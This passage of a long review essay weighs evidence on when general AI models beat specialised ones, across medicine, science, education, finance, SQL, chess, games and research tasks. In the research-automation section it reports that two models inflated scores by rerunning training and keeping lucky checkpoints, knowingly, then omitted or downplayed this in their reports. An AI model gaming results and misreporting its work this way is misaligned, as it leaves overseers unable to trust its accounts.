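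A third study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), did not depend on any company's users. Its benchmark was built from 100 written requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, with ten variations of each. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions by how much harm taking or omitting them would do. Palmer reports that in the July 2026 version, four clinical products made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Doximity's product scored highest, a result that OpenEvidence disputes. The differences among the four products were not statistically significant.

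Wu and colleagues also typed some of the cases into the products' websites by hand. Wherever they could compare the two methods, the products did worse through the websites than through the API. The manual tests took place slightly earlier, so updates may explain part of the difference, but the result still supports the reviewers' complaint about the NYU study. NOHARM is itself biased towards complete answers. Most of the severe errors were omissions, and the general models did better when asked to be complete, though the clinical products as a group still stayed ahead.

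This evidence suggests that general models did better than two clinical products in the versions NYU's doctors would have encountered in early 2026. The evidence does not support the claim that general models are better at medicine overall.

### A test of products, not of medical training

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are also built on language models. Their makers don't publish which models they use or how they trained them, so the NYU study can't isolate the effect of medical training from that of the rest of the product. The general models also had web search switched on, so in effect the study compared two kinds of system that could both search.

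A clinical product could lose because its underlying model is older or smaller, or because its search brings up the wrong references, a risk that Oermann pointed out to Palmer. It could also write unclearly or refuse too often. None of these reasons would mean that medical training is useless, but the poor showing against Google's free summaries suggests that a curated medical library adds less than its sellers claim, at least for short questions. To measure the value of medical training, researchers would need to test the same model with and without it, using the same search engine and documents.

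The NYU researchers also see a role for specialisation. TechTarget reports that they suggest hospitals develop their own language models using institutional data, and use general models alongside them for less sensitive work.

### Science

On questions about experimental results, general models outscored models with extra training in science, on average. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,116 such questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Most require the model to read evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and decide which conclusion it supports. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four science models averaged 25.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 54.9%.

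The science models are a narrow sample. All four belong to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern series, because few other science models can handle images. The best scored 29.0%, higher than several of the general models. The general models included some of the newest and most expensive in the world, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of specialisation from those of size or training method. Han and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose own general models were in the comparison, although none came first.

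The errors may explain why science training did not help more. The most common was misreading the image, such as reading the wrong value off a curve. Another was answering from familiar science when the image showed something different. More training on scientific text would do little to prevent misreading and might make the other error worse. When the researchers removed the images, average accuracy across all 28 models fell from about 35% to 21%. The science models scored only four points above that 21% even with the images.

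### Education

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ELBench*, tested seven general models and two that Chinese researchers had trained further for education. The two specialised models, InnoSpark-235B and its safety-trained version Safe-InnoSpark, started from a large general model. ELBench has four parts:

| Part of the benchmark | Seven general models | InnoSpark-235B | Safe-InnoSpark |
|---|---|---|---|
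| General knowledge and reasoning | 83.2–93.4 | 74.2 | 68.0 |
| Safety | 70.2–89.7 | 78.0 | 87.6 |
| Basic teaching | 79.2–94.6 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| Educational judgement | 69.5–75.3 | 65.9 | 65.2 |

The specialised models ranked in the middle on basic teaching, which includes explaining a topic and guiding a pupil through a problem. They came last in educational judgement, which includes choosing the best response to a classroom situation. Jiang and colleagues report that general models matched or passed the specialists' education scores within months of their release, through ordinary version updates.

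This admission is more credible because three of the benchmark's authors also helped create InnoSpark, so they were reporting a disappointing result for their own work. However, the basic teaching score is based on only 45 items, and the study did not test the general model InnoSpark was built on. The education training may have improved that model a good deal and still left it weaker than newer models.

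Further training can work when its target is clear. Safe-InnoSpark scored almost ten points higher than InnoSpark on safety and refused 99.7% of the requests labelled in the benchmark as ones a model should decline. Some of those requests were unacceptable only under Chinese norms, so a higher score is not better in every country.

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for why specialised training in education helps so little. The first is that much teaching material is public, so a general model has probably seen it already. The second is that questions of educational judgement, unlike those in mathematics or programming, have no agreed right answer for developers to reward. The second explanation applies to general models too, which may be why all nine scored fairly low on judgement.

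### Medical images and biological sequences

In the comparisons so far, the general models mostly had no deliberate training for the test, and a little of it can change the result. *Can Common VLMs Rival Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared general and medical models that handle both images and text. The tasks were diagnosing disease from scans and answering questions about medical images. Without further training, the medical models did better on the kinds of image they had been trained on. After light fine-tuning, which changed only a small share of the weights, the general models matched or beat them.

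In this study, a general model still needed medical data, but a modest amount was enough to replace much more medical training. The models studied, such as CLIP and LLaVA, are small and old by current standards, so the result is better evidence about training than about which model a hospital should buy.

General capability can also make the same field data more useful. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's report on Intern-S1-Pro (2026) compares that model with Biology-Instruction, a specialised model for questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. Both trained on the same biological data, and Intern-S1-Pro did better. *Science Edge Evaluation* counts Intern-S1-Pro as a science specialist, but it is more general than Biology-Instruction, which only handles biological sequences.

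If the broader model learned more from the same examples, its general capability complemented the biological data. But Intern-S1-Pro, with about a trillion weights, is also far larger than Biology-Instruction, and a larger network can learn more from the same data regardless of its other training. Intern-S1-Pro's developers had also rewritten the text of the biological examples, which may have made them easier to learn from. A fair test would give the rewritten data to two models of the same size, one with broad training and one without.

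### What the wins have in common

General models tend to win when much of the relevant knowledge is public, as it is in medical textbooks, financial news, programming problems and lesson plans. They also tend to win when people can put the task and its answer into words. The science questions and medical scans are partial exceptions because they involve images, but general training now usually includes images too.

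The winning general model is also usually newer and larger. BloombergGPT lost to a model from the same month that OpenAI had almost certainly trained with far more computing power. InnoSpark lost to later models, and o1-ioi lost to OpenAI's next general model. A specialised model does not improve after release unless its developer retrains it, while its general competitors may improve every few months.

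If a general model wins mainly because it is newer, the specialised model's developer can repeat the field-specific training on the latest general model. OpenEvidence's reported lead with Darwin may be an example, but the company has not published enough about the model to tell. If the general model wins because it already knows the public material, repeating the training will add little unless the developer has data the general model has never seen.

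## Where do specialised models still win, and why?

Specialised models still beat general ones at some tasks, including a few that involve only reading and writing. In several recent cases the specialist is a general model with further training, so it has a good deal of general capability too. Its advantage usually comes from experts' private judgement, cleaner training examples or far more practice at the task.

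### Judgement that is not public

Employees of an investment firm make many small decisions whose reasons they never write down. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Thinking Machines, June 2026) describes training a model on such decisions at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, using six document-sorting tasks. In three, the model decides whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going, or whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. In the other three, it separates new analysis from boilerplate in research reports, emails and other documents.

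An answer counted as correct if it agreed with Bridgewater's own investors. Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% with prompts that only stated each task. Experts then wrote fuller instructions and reworded some of the questions. For example, the models did better when they could label an article "relevant but uninteresting". That label fits news of a small company's stock market launch, which is relevant to finance but of little interest to a fund that studies whole economies. Such changes raised accuracy to the mid-70s, and the best model reached 78.2%. Automatic methods of improving the prompts did not raise accuracy any further.

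The investors found the tasks easy but struggled to explain their decisions. They would skip an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland but read one about shares falling after Trump threatened China with tariffs, although both mix geopolitics and finance. Written instructions can include only the judgement that experts manage to put into words. Labelled examples can convey more, because training fits the model to the decisions themselves, even when the experts can't explain them.

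The researchers first trained models on labels bought from non-experts, but the models did badly because many of the labels were wrong. Having investors check every label would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the bought labels and ran it on the same documents. If the model's output differed from a label it had trained on, either the document was difficult or the label was wrong, so an investor looked at it. This saves a lot of time, but it can miss mistakes that the labellers made consistently. If they had marked every small stock market launch as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and the investors would not have checked those labels.

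The researchers started from Qwen3-235B, a general model whose weights anyone can download, and trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They tested the trained model on documents they had kept out of training.

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leading general models, plain prompts | about 50% |
| Best general model, expert prompts | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
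| Qwen3-235B after a simple training run | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the full training | 84.7% |

The fully trained model made 29.8% fewer errors than the best general model, but the simple training run did not beat the general model. To do so, the researchers had to alternate the tasks from one batch of examples to the next, limit the effect of extreme updates, and penalise the model for drifting too far from its best earlier version. When they left out any one of these refinements, accuracy fell to between 72% and 75%. A firm with equally good labels but less skill in training could easily have concluded that the general model was better.

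The study compares a model that learned from labels with models that received only instructions. A leading general model trained on the same labels might have done better still. The newest general model named in the study is GPT-5.4, which is now several versions old. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service the researchers used for training. The hedge fund's version, Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, discloses that the pay of those who prepared it depends partly on the firm's revenues.

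### Answers that a computer can check

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning an ordinary question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The web contains plenty of SQL, so general models have seen many examples. Even so, *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) reports that a specialised model beat GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 on a corrected version of BIRD, a benchmark of realistic database questions.

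The two general models scored in the mid-80s. The specialised model, ReViSQL-K2.6, scored 91.37% with one attempt at each question. With 16 attempts, choosing a query from the largest group that returned the same result, it scored 92.97%. Zhu and Choi (2026) point out in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* that this exceeds the human score of 92.96%, but people earned that score on a different set of questions. The model's 95% confidence interval is 90.4% to 94.9%, so it roughly matched people.

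Researchers built ReViSQL-K2.6 by further training Kimi-K2.6, a strong general model. During training, the model wrote SQL queries, and a computer ran each one and compared the result with that of a reference query. Automatic checking alone can't explain the specialist's win, because general models can learn from it too, as OpenAI's o3 did in programming. The researchers' main advantage was probably that they noticed how unreliable the checking was and fixed it.

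Experts examined 2,500 of BIRD's training examples and corrected something in 61% of them. More than half of the reference queries were wrong. Training on the corrected examples raised Kimi-K2.6's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. Training on the original set, which is 3.8 times as large, lowered it by 7.0 points because the model learned to repeat the errors. Judging by these figures, Kimi-K2.6 started at about 81%, behind the two general models it later overtook.

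A wrong query can also return the right result by luck. For example, if the question asks for a customer's average order value and the model averages the prices of individual items instead, the results will match when every order contains one item. In a trial run, 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the reference. The researchers added a program that checks whether two queries would also agree on other data, and cut the reward from 1 to 0.8 when they would not.

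They also penalised the model for failing to list and check the definitions that came with a question. In one case, the notes defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of zero, but the model had counted any value below 5. Together, the two changes added another 2.8 points. Of the errors that remained after this training, 69% came from ambiguous questions, which more practice is unlikely to fix.

Specialised training alone does not guarantee good results. OmniSQL-32B, a smaller specialised model trained on 2.5 million synthetic examples and BIRD's original training set, scored at least 12.7 points below ReViSQL-K2.6. The two models differ in size and training method as well as data, but the result fits the view that general capability and good domain data complement each other.

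### Chess, proteins and weather

Specialised chess programs are rated far above general models, which were still weak players in 2025. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 was the only one of the rated models to play better than the average chess.com user. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions that each have a single best move. In December 2025, the best general model found fewer than 40% of these moves. Five human players each tried a sample of 20, and the best two found 75%.

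General models have since improved a lot. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimated the ratings of two leading general models from 32 games each against chess engines, and compared the models with Queen, their own system for playing chess and explaining its moves. Queen contains a chess network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that network's own rating.

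| Player | Rating on the Lichess scale |
|---|---|
| Leela network, without search | 2987 |
| Median human grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

On this kind of scale, a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro would therefore score about one point in 90 games against the Leela network, which has only 240 million weights. The ratings are rough, and the comparison did not include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

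General capability is also a poor guide to which language model plays better. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had general models play one another without tools. Gemini 3 Pro finished 1,089 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, although the two came out in the same month. Some of the gap may reflect mistakes about the rules, because a model that proposed four illegal moves in a row lost the game.

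Chess engines owe much of their strength to search. An engine tries a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers, and scores the positions it reaches. It picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest reply. It can skip many positions. If one move guarantees a small advantage and the opponent could answer another by winning the queen, the engine can ignore the other replies to that second move. Stockfish, a leading engine, searches millions of positions per second, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Language models rely more on recognising patterns.

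Self-play provides almost unlimited practice. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and played against itself. Its search found better moves than its network would have chosen alone. Training the network to predict those moves and the results of the games made it stronger, and the stronger network improved the next round of search. The rules determine who won, so no expert has to label anything.

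Engines can also have the structure of the game built into them. The Leela network has one input for each of the 64 squares, whereas a language model has to work out the position from a line of letters and numbers. But this structure is not essential. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a Llama language model on chess and estimated its rating at 2630, compared with about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old general model. An ordinary language model design can therefore support very strong chess, and general models fall short mainly because they lack practice.

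Built-in structure probably matters more for predicting protein shapes. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, on protein shapes measured in laboratories. The model compares a protein's sequence with those of related proteins, because parts that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. Its network is also designed to favour estimates of the distances between parts that are consistent in three dimensions. Training on scientific articles that describe these principles gives a general model little practice at predicting the positions of thousands of atoms.

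Weather models likewise learn from measurements. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a neural network, AIFS, alongside its physics-based forecasts. AIFS learned from decades of past weather on a global grid. It predicts conditions six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours. Researchers usually judge weather and protein models against measurements or physics simulations, so we can't tell from the published scores how far these models are ahead of a general language model.

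A more general model can beat a narrower one even when a field's data isn't ordinary language. Intern-S1-Pro, for example, beat a narrower model on DNA and protein questions. General models may do well with such data if their developers include enough of it in training.

### Cost and speed

A smaller specialised model can be the better choice even when it is no more accurate, because it can be cheaper to run. Zhu and Choi trained Qwen3-235B on the corrected database examples and compared it with OpenSearch, a system that guides GPT-5.2 through several steps for each question. On one version of the benchmark, the trained model scored 88.75% and OpenSearch 88.15%, a difference of three questions out of 498. The trained model cost $0.0077 per query, and OpenSearch cost $0.056.

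That saves almost five cents per query, but the company has to pay for the training first. If the experts' time and the training cost, say, $50,000, it would need about a million queries to recover the money. A large bank might run that many, but a small firm probably would not. In the finance study, the trained model was 13.8 times cheaper per task than the general model, but that figure also covers only the cost of running the models. It depends on what each supplier charges, so it doesn't directly measure how much computing the models need.

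Extra accuracy can also be expensive for a specialised model. ReViSQL-K2.6 costs $0.035 for one attempt at a question and $0.56 for 16. The additional attempts raise accuracy by 1.6 points, so each extra correct answer costs about $33. That could be worthwhile before a large investment but not for a routine sales report. Zhu and colleagues say the model costs 12–15% as much as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5, but they don't specify whether they mean one attempt or 16.

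Specialised models can also be much faster. The Leela network can choose a move in a single pass, while Epoch AI lets a general model write up to a million tokens on each chess puzzle. Even if the general model found the same move, it would be too slow for a program that has to evaluate thousands of positions.

### Giving a general model a specialised tool

A general model that can run a chess engine can copy the engine's moves and then explain the game in plain language. It could use a weather model or a specialised database model in the same way. For a user who only cares about the result, it may then not matter whether the general model can match specialised models on its own.

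Queen provides some evidence about such combinations, although its two parts are joined more closely than a general model and a tool usually are. Bhaskar and colleagues fed the Leela network's internal signals into SmolLM3, a small general language model with little chess training. They taught it to read the signals by asking where the pieces stood and what they could do. Then they had it analyse the positions its candidate moves would lead to, and trained it on the combined analysis. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

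They also trained two early versions, one without the chess network and one with the network but no training in how to read it. Both were rated 514, the rating given to a system that lost every game, while the complete version was rated 1782 at the same stage, so the language model needed both the chess network and some training in how to use it.

The combination lets Queen both play and explain chess fairly well, but it is not the best at either. Its rating is 290 points below the Leela network's, so the network alone is the better choice for anyone who wants only the best move. The leading general models explain chess better than Queen does. Queen scored 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts, compared with 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge.

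A general model that uses a specialised tool still depends on domain training. Somebody had to train the chess network, and the language model's general capability did not replace any of that work. Without access to an engine, the model has to play at its own level. Even with tools, it needs enough knowledge of the field to choose a suitable one and notice when the result makes no sense.

A general model could replace more of the work if it trained the specialist itself. In chess, it could write the software for self-play and use the rules of the game for feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote explanations of chess positions for Queen's training. But Queen was stronger at each of the four stages compared when the first explanations were generated from Stockfish's handwritten rules instead. Little of Queen's playing strength therefore comes from the general model's help.

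Some training data still depends on people. When OpenAI's o3 checked the database project's training examples for errors, 90.6% of the errors it flagged were real, but it found only 24.5% of the errors that human experts found. Newer models would probably find more, since o3 dates from 2025. The finance labels are harder to replace, because they record what particular investors consider worth reading. A more capable model might learn more from each label, but the investors would still have to provide some.

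## How well do general models cope in fields they were barely trained on?

General models now do well at small, self-contained tasks that seem to be new to them, such as games with unexplained rules. They do worse on new problems that need long, open-ended work. Outsiders can rarely confirm that a task was new to a model, so it is hard to tell how much of this success comes from general capability.

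Training data drawn from much of the public web covers most fields, so researchers have to find or create unfamiliar tasks. They invent games or use human languages with few written texts, programming languages that hardly anyone uses, and research published after a model's training data ends. None of these is completely new to the model, because a rare language still has nouns and verbs, and a new research method builds on old ones.

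Unfamiliar tasks also become familiar over time. Once a test is public, it can end up in the next model's training data, and developers can write practice tasks that resemble it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) points out that AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data, which makes it harder to tell what falls outside a model's training.

### Rare languages

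Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and the web contains almost no text in it. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. It scored the models' translations of new sentences from 0 to 100, based on how many short runs of letters matched a correct translation. The best model scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

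In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a whole grammar book of Kalamang at once, translated into the language about as well as a person who had learned from the same book. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested the book's explanations and example sentences separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They found that almost all the benefit came from the examples, not from the grammar explanations the model had seemed to learn from. A small translation model fine-tuned on those examples did about as well as a large model with the book.

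The models in these studies were therefore mostly reusing words and phrases from translated sentences, which is a narrower skill than applying a grammatical rule. They are also obsolete, and a current model's results on the same test would be hard to interpret because it may well have trained on the grammar, which is free to download.

Obscure programming languages allow a similar test, with the advantage that a computer can check the answers. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) uses five languages that programmers designed mainly as jokes or puzzles. One of them, Brainfuck, uses only eight different symbols, all punctuation marks. Leading models of the time solved 85–95% of ordinary programming problems, but no more than 11% of equivalent problems in these languages.

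Public code in the five languages is at least a thousand times scarcer than code in Python, but the languages are also hard in themselves. An experienced programmer who knows all eight Brainfuck symbols would still find programming in it slow and error-prone. The scores may also be out of date, since they predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and results on another test from the same month went out of date very quickly.

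### Games without instructions

That other test is ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced as a set of short, turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and assume only basic ideas such as that of an object. People can solve all of them, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

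By 24 July, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported two scores for OpenAI's next model on unpublished games, and the difference came from memory. The model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and software condensed the history when it got too long.

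Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With OpenAI's memory features switched on, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning, while writing only a sixth as much text. Some of the low scores earlier in the year were therefore probably due to forgetting rather than an inability to work out new rules.

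Players score higher on the benchmark when they use fewer actions, because the number of actions measures how much experience a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. GPT-6 Astra, using its provider's memory features, needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. The median is a demanding comparison because it excludes people who gave up.

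OpenAI's announcement reports the highest score from any reasoning setting. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay*, 2026) that companies can raise their scores by rerunning tests under different conditions. The choice of conditions matters little here, because ARC Prize's scores with the memory features all fall between 96.7% and 99.9%.

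A more serious problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the model was trained on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the training only in general terms. Some ARC-AGI-3 games are public, and a developer could easily produce thousands more in the same style. If OpenAI trained the model on such games, the score partly reflects domain-specific training.

The model had to work out the rules of each hidden game for itself. It did this by recording objects, positions and rules in its own compact shorthand, which it then used to plan moves. That is a useful general skill, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not regard the result as proof of human-level general intelligence.

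### Getting better with practice

Epoch AI uses *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, to test whether models start out bad at an unfamiliar task and then improve, as people usually do in a new job. Players build a deck of 24 cards and try to complete up to 21 objectives over five in-game days. Obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The models get the rulebook, a card database and a map. They play the same five days 10 or 30 times and can take notes between attempts.

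In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played no better at the end than at the beginning. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards per round to fatigue, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also kept choosing similar decks, although the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Poor note-taking was only part of the problem, because a strategy guide from an experienced player gained them just 2 to 3.5 objectives. A more detailed guide later helped more.

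These results lasted only a few months. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to Epoch AI's page listing the work of its researcher, *Benjamin Ou*. Epoch AI has since banned the card. The ban makes sense for a test of learning, but the best human player had used the same trick, and finding it is also a kind of learning.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that leading models score above the median person on average. It measures learning by comparing a model's best score after eight practice games with its best score without practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude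 Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

The human sample in this comparison is small. Epoch AI recruited 15 people through its researchers' contacts, and two dropped out. Some already knew the game. Epoch AI measured people's learning by comparing their first two games with their last two, but the first two did not count, so people may have tried less hard in them. That would exaggerate how much they learned and make the models' progress look slightly worse than it is.

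The models in this test store what they learn in their notes, since their weights do not change. Specialised game programs instead learn by adjusting their weights over an enormous number of games. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes such a program for *Slay the Spire*, a popular card-based video game. The program started with almost no knowledge of the game and played 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 games at a very high difficulty.

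Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that general models win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest. These settings may differ from those in the Amber Eye test. General models can play a new game reasonably well after a handful of attempts, whereas the specialist needs millions. But where simulating the game takes little compute, running millions of attempts is easy, so the general model's quick learning gives it little advantage.

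### Research newer than the training data

Recent research papers provide unfamiliar problems with known solutions. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI that used a training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The method was too new to be in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI asked both models to invent a training method that would beat a strong older one, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access. It then compared their improvement over the older method with that of the human researchers:

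share of human gain = (model's method − older method) / (human method − older method)

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous reading. But its method slowed training a lot, and the figure was 15% when Epoch AI compared results after similar training times. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve on the older one.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest ones. Transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out.

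Unfamiliarity can't explain all of this failure. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably trained on the human researchers' paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of the method, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several bad results. In another experiment, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 the paper, and the model could not match the human score. The models therefore had trouble carrying out the idea as well as thinking of it.

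Machine learning is also one of the fields that general models know best, so only the method was new to them. The human standard is high because Epoch AI picked a paper that had succeeded, while most research ideas fail and never become papers. Many human researchers might not reach 15% either if they were given the same task and computing budget. Epoch AI has tested only one innovation so far.

Princeton's CRUX project gave AI agents research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. Those researchers judged the agents' papers and rejected them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. When reviewers criticised their work, the agents added caveats.

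The board-game models in July had a similar weakness. They kept to familiar decks when they should have been trying others. Newer models have improved at the game, but it is less clear whether they have also become better at abandoning a bad research idea, because research, unlike a game, often doesn't provide a score after every attempt.

### Does training in mathematics or code help elsewhere?

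Developers train models intensively in mathematics and programming. If this training also improved unrelated skills, a model could become good at a field without being trained in it. This kind of improvement, called far transfer, is rare in people.

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 openly available models that did very well on mathematics benchmarks. They compared each model's gains in mathematics with its gains in other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and coding, and in tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Some of the models also improved in other fields, but others did not.

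Those models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone, once by imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, and once by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning tended to improve other skills as well, whereas imitation often damaged them.

A likely reason is that imitation pushes a model towards someone else's way of writing, which changes its behaviour on every kind of task. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens solutions the model could already produce. The researchers' measurements fit this explanation, because imitation changed the model's internal signals and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

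In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues found the same contrast when they changed a rule between training and testing. They trained a model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%. The improvement was small, considering how little the rule had changed.

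*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on unfamiliar fields. The researchers used reinforcement learning on six kinds of problem and checked how training on one affected performance on the others. Performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, improved easily with training in other fields, but improvement on logic puzzles, simulation problems and questions about tables, which are rarer, required training on those kinds of problem.

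If this pattern holds generally, training in mathematics helps a model use what it has already learned about another field, but can't make up for having learned very little. General reasoning would then complement field knowledge but not substitute for it. However, these experiments used fairly small models and much less reinforcement learning than leading developers now use. Those developers could run the same comparison on their largest models but have not published one.

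### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave the best-known argument that AI models are over-trained specialists. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks AI models are like the first student, only more so. He concluded that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025).

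The comparison would explain why a model can win programming contests but still make silly mistakes in ordinary work. Sutskever partly blames developers for choosing training exercises with benchmarks in mind.

But this doesn't show that the 10,000 hours harmed the first student. The two students get similar results in contests, so the one who needed a hundredth of the practice probably had more ability already. A similar selection effect makes early practice and breadth look like alternatives among elite athletes. For AI, the argument implies that the more a model has been trained for a benchmark, the weaker a high score is as evidence of general capability. That is a good reason to test models on unfamiliar tasks, but it is not a basis for predicting how well they will do.

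Patel suggested in the interview that pretraining resembles the 10,000 hours of practice, except that the developer doesn't have to arrange the practice because it is already somewhere in the data. On this view, a model may have had the equivalent of long practice in hundreds of fields, and the gaps between them may be small enough that it rarely matters how badly the model generalises. Kellogg instead concluded from the interview that general intelligence requires learning from the real world. Sutskever said that people know very little compared with these models and rely on learning as they go.

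Results from 2026 have weakened his claim without refuting it. The flat scores on *Earthborne Rangers* in July were what he would have predicted. By the end of the year, models were learning that game almost as well as people do, and GPT-6 Astra had needed fewer actions than most people to solve ARC-AGI-3. But people reach the same level from far less data overall. Those tests count only experience inside the game, and leave out the trillions of words a model trained on beforehand and any practice on similar games.

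### The attack on HAWK

The strongest evidence that general models can do more than a student who has only drilled contest problems comes from cryptography. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack.

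HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. A symmetry of a lattice is a transformation that moves its points but leaves the lattice as a whole unchanged. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry could be used in an attack if it could be found efficiently, but they did not know whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice. Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry, which reduced the expected number of steps needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

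Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and bigger keys would remove much of it. Leiden University acknowledges the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), although its own researchers helped design the scheme.

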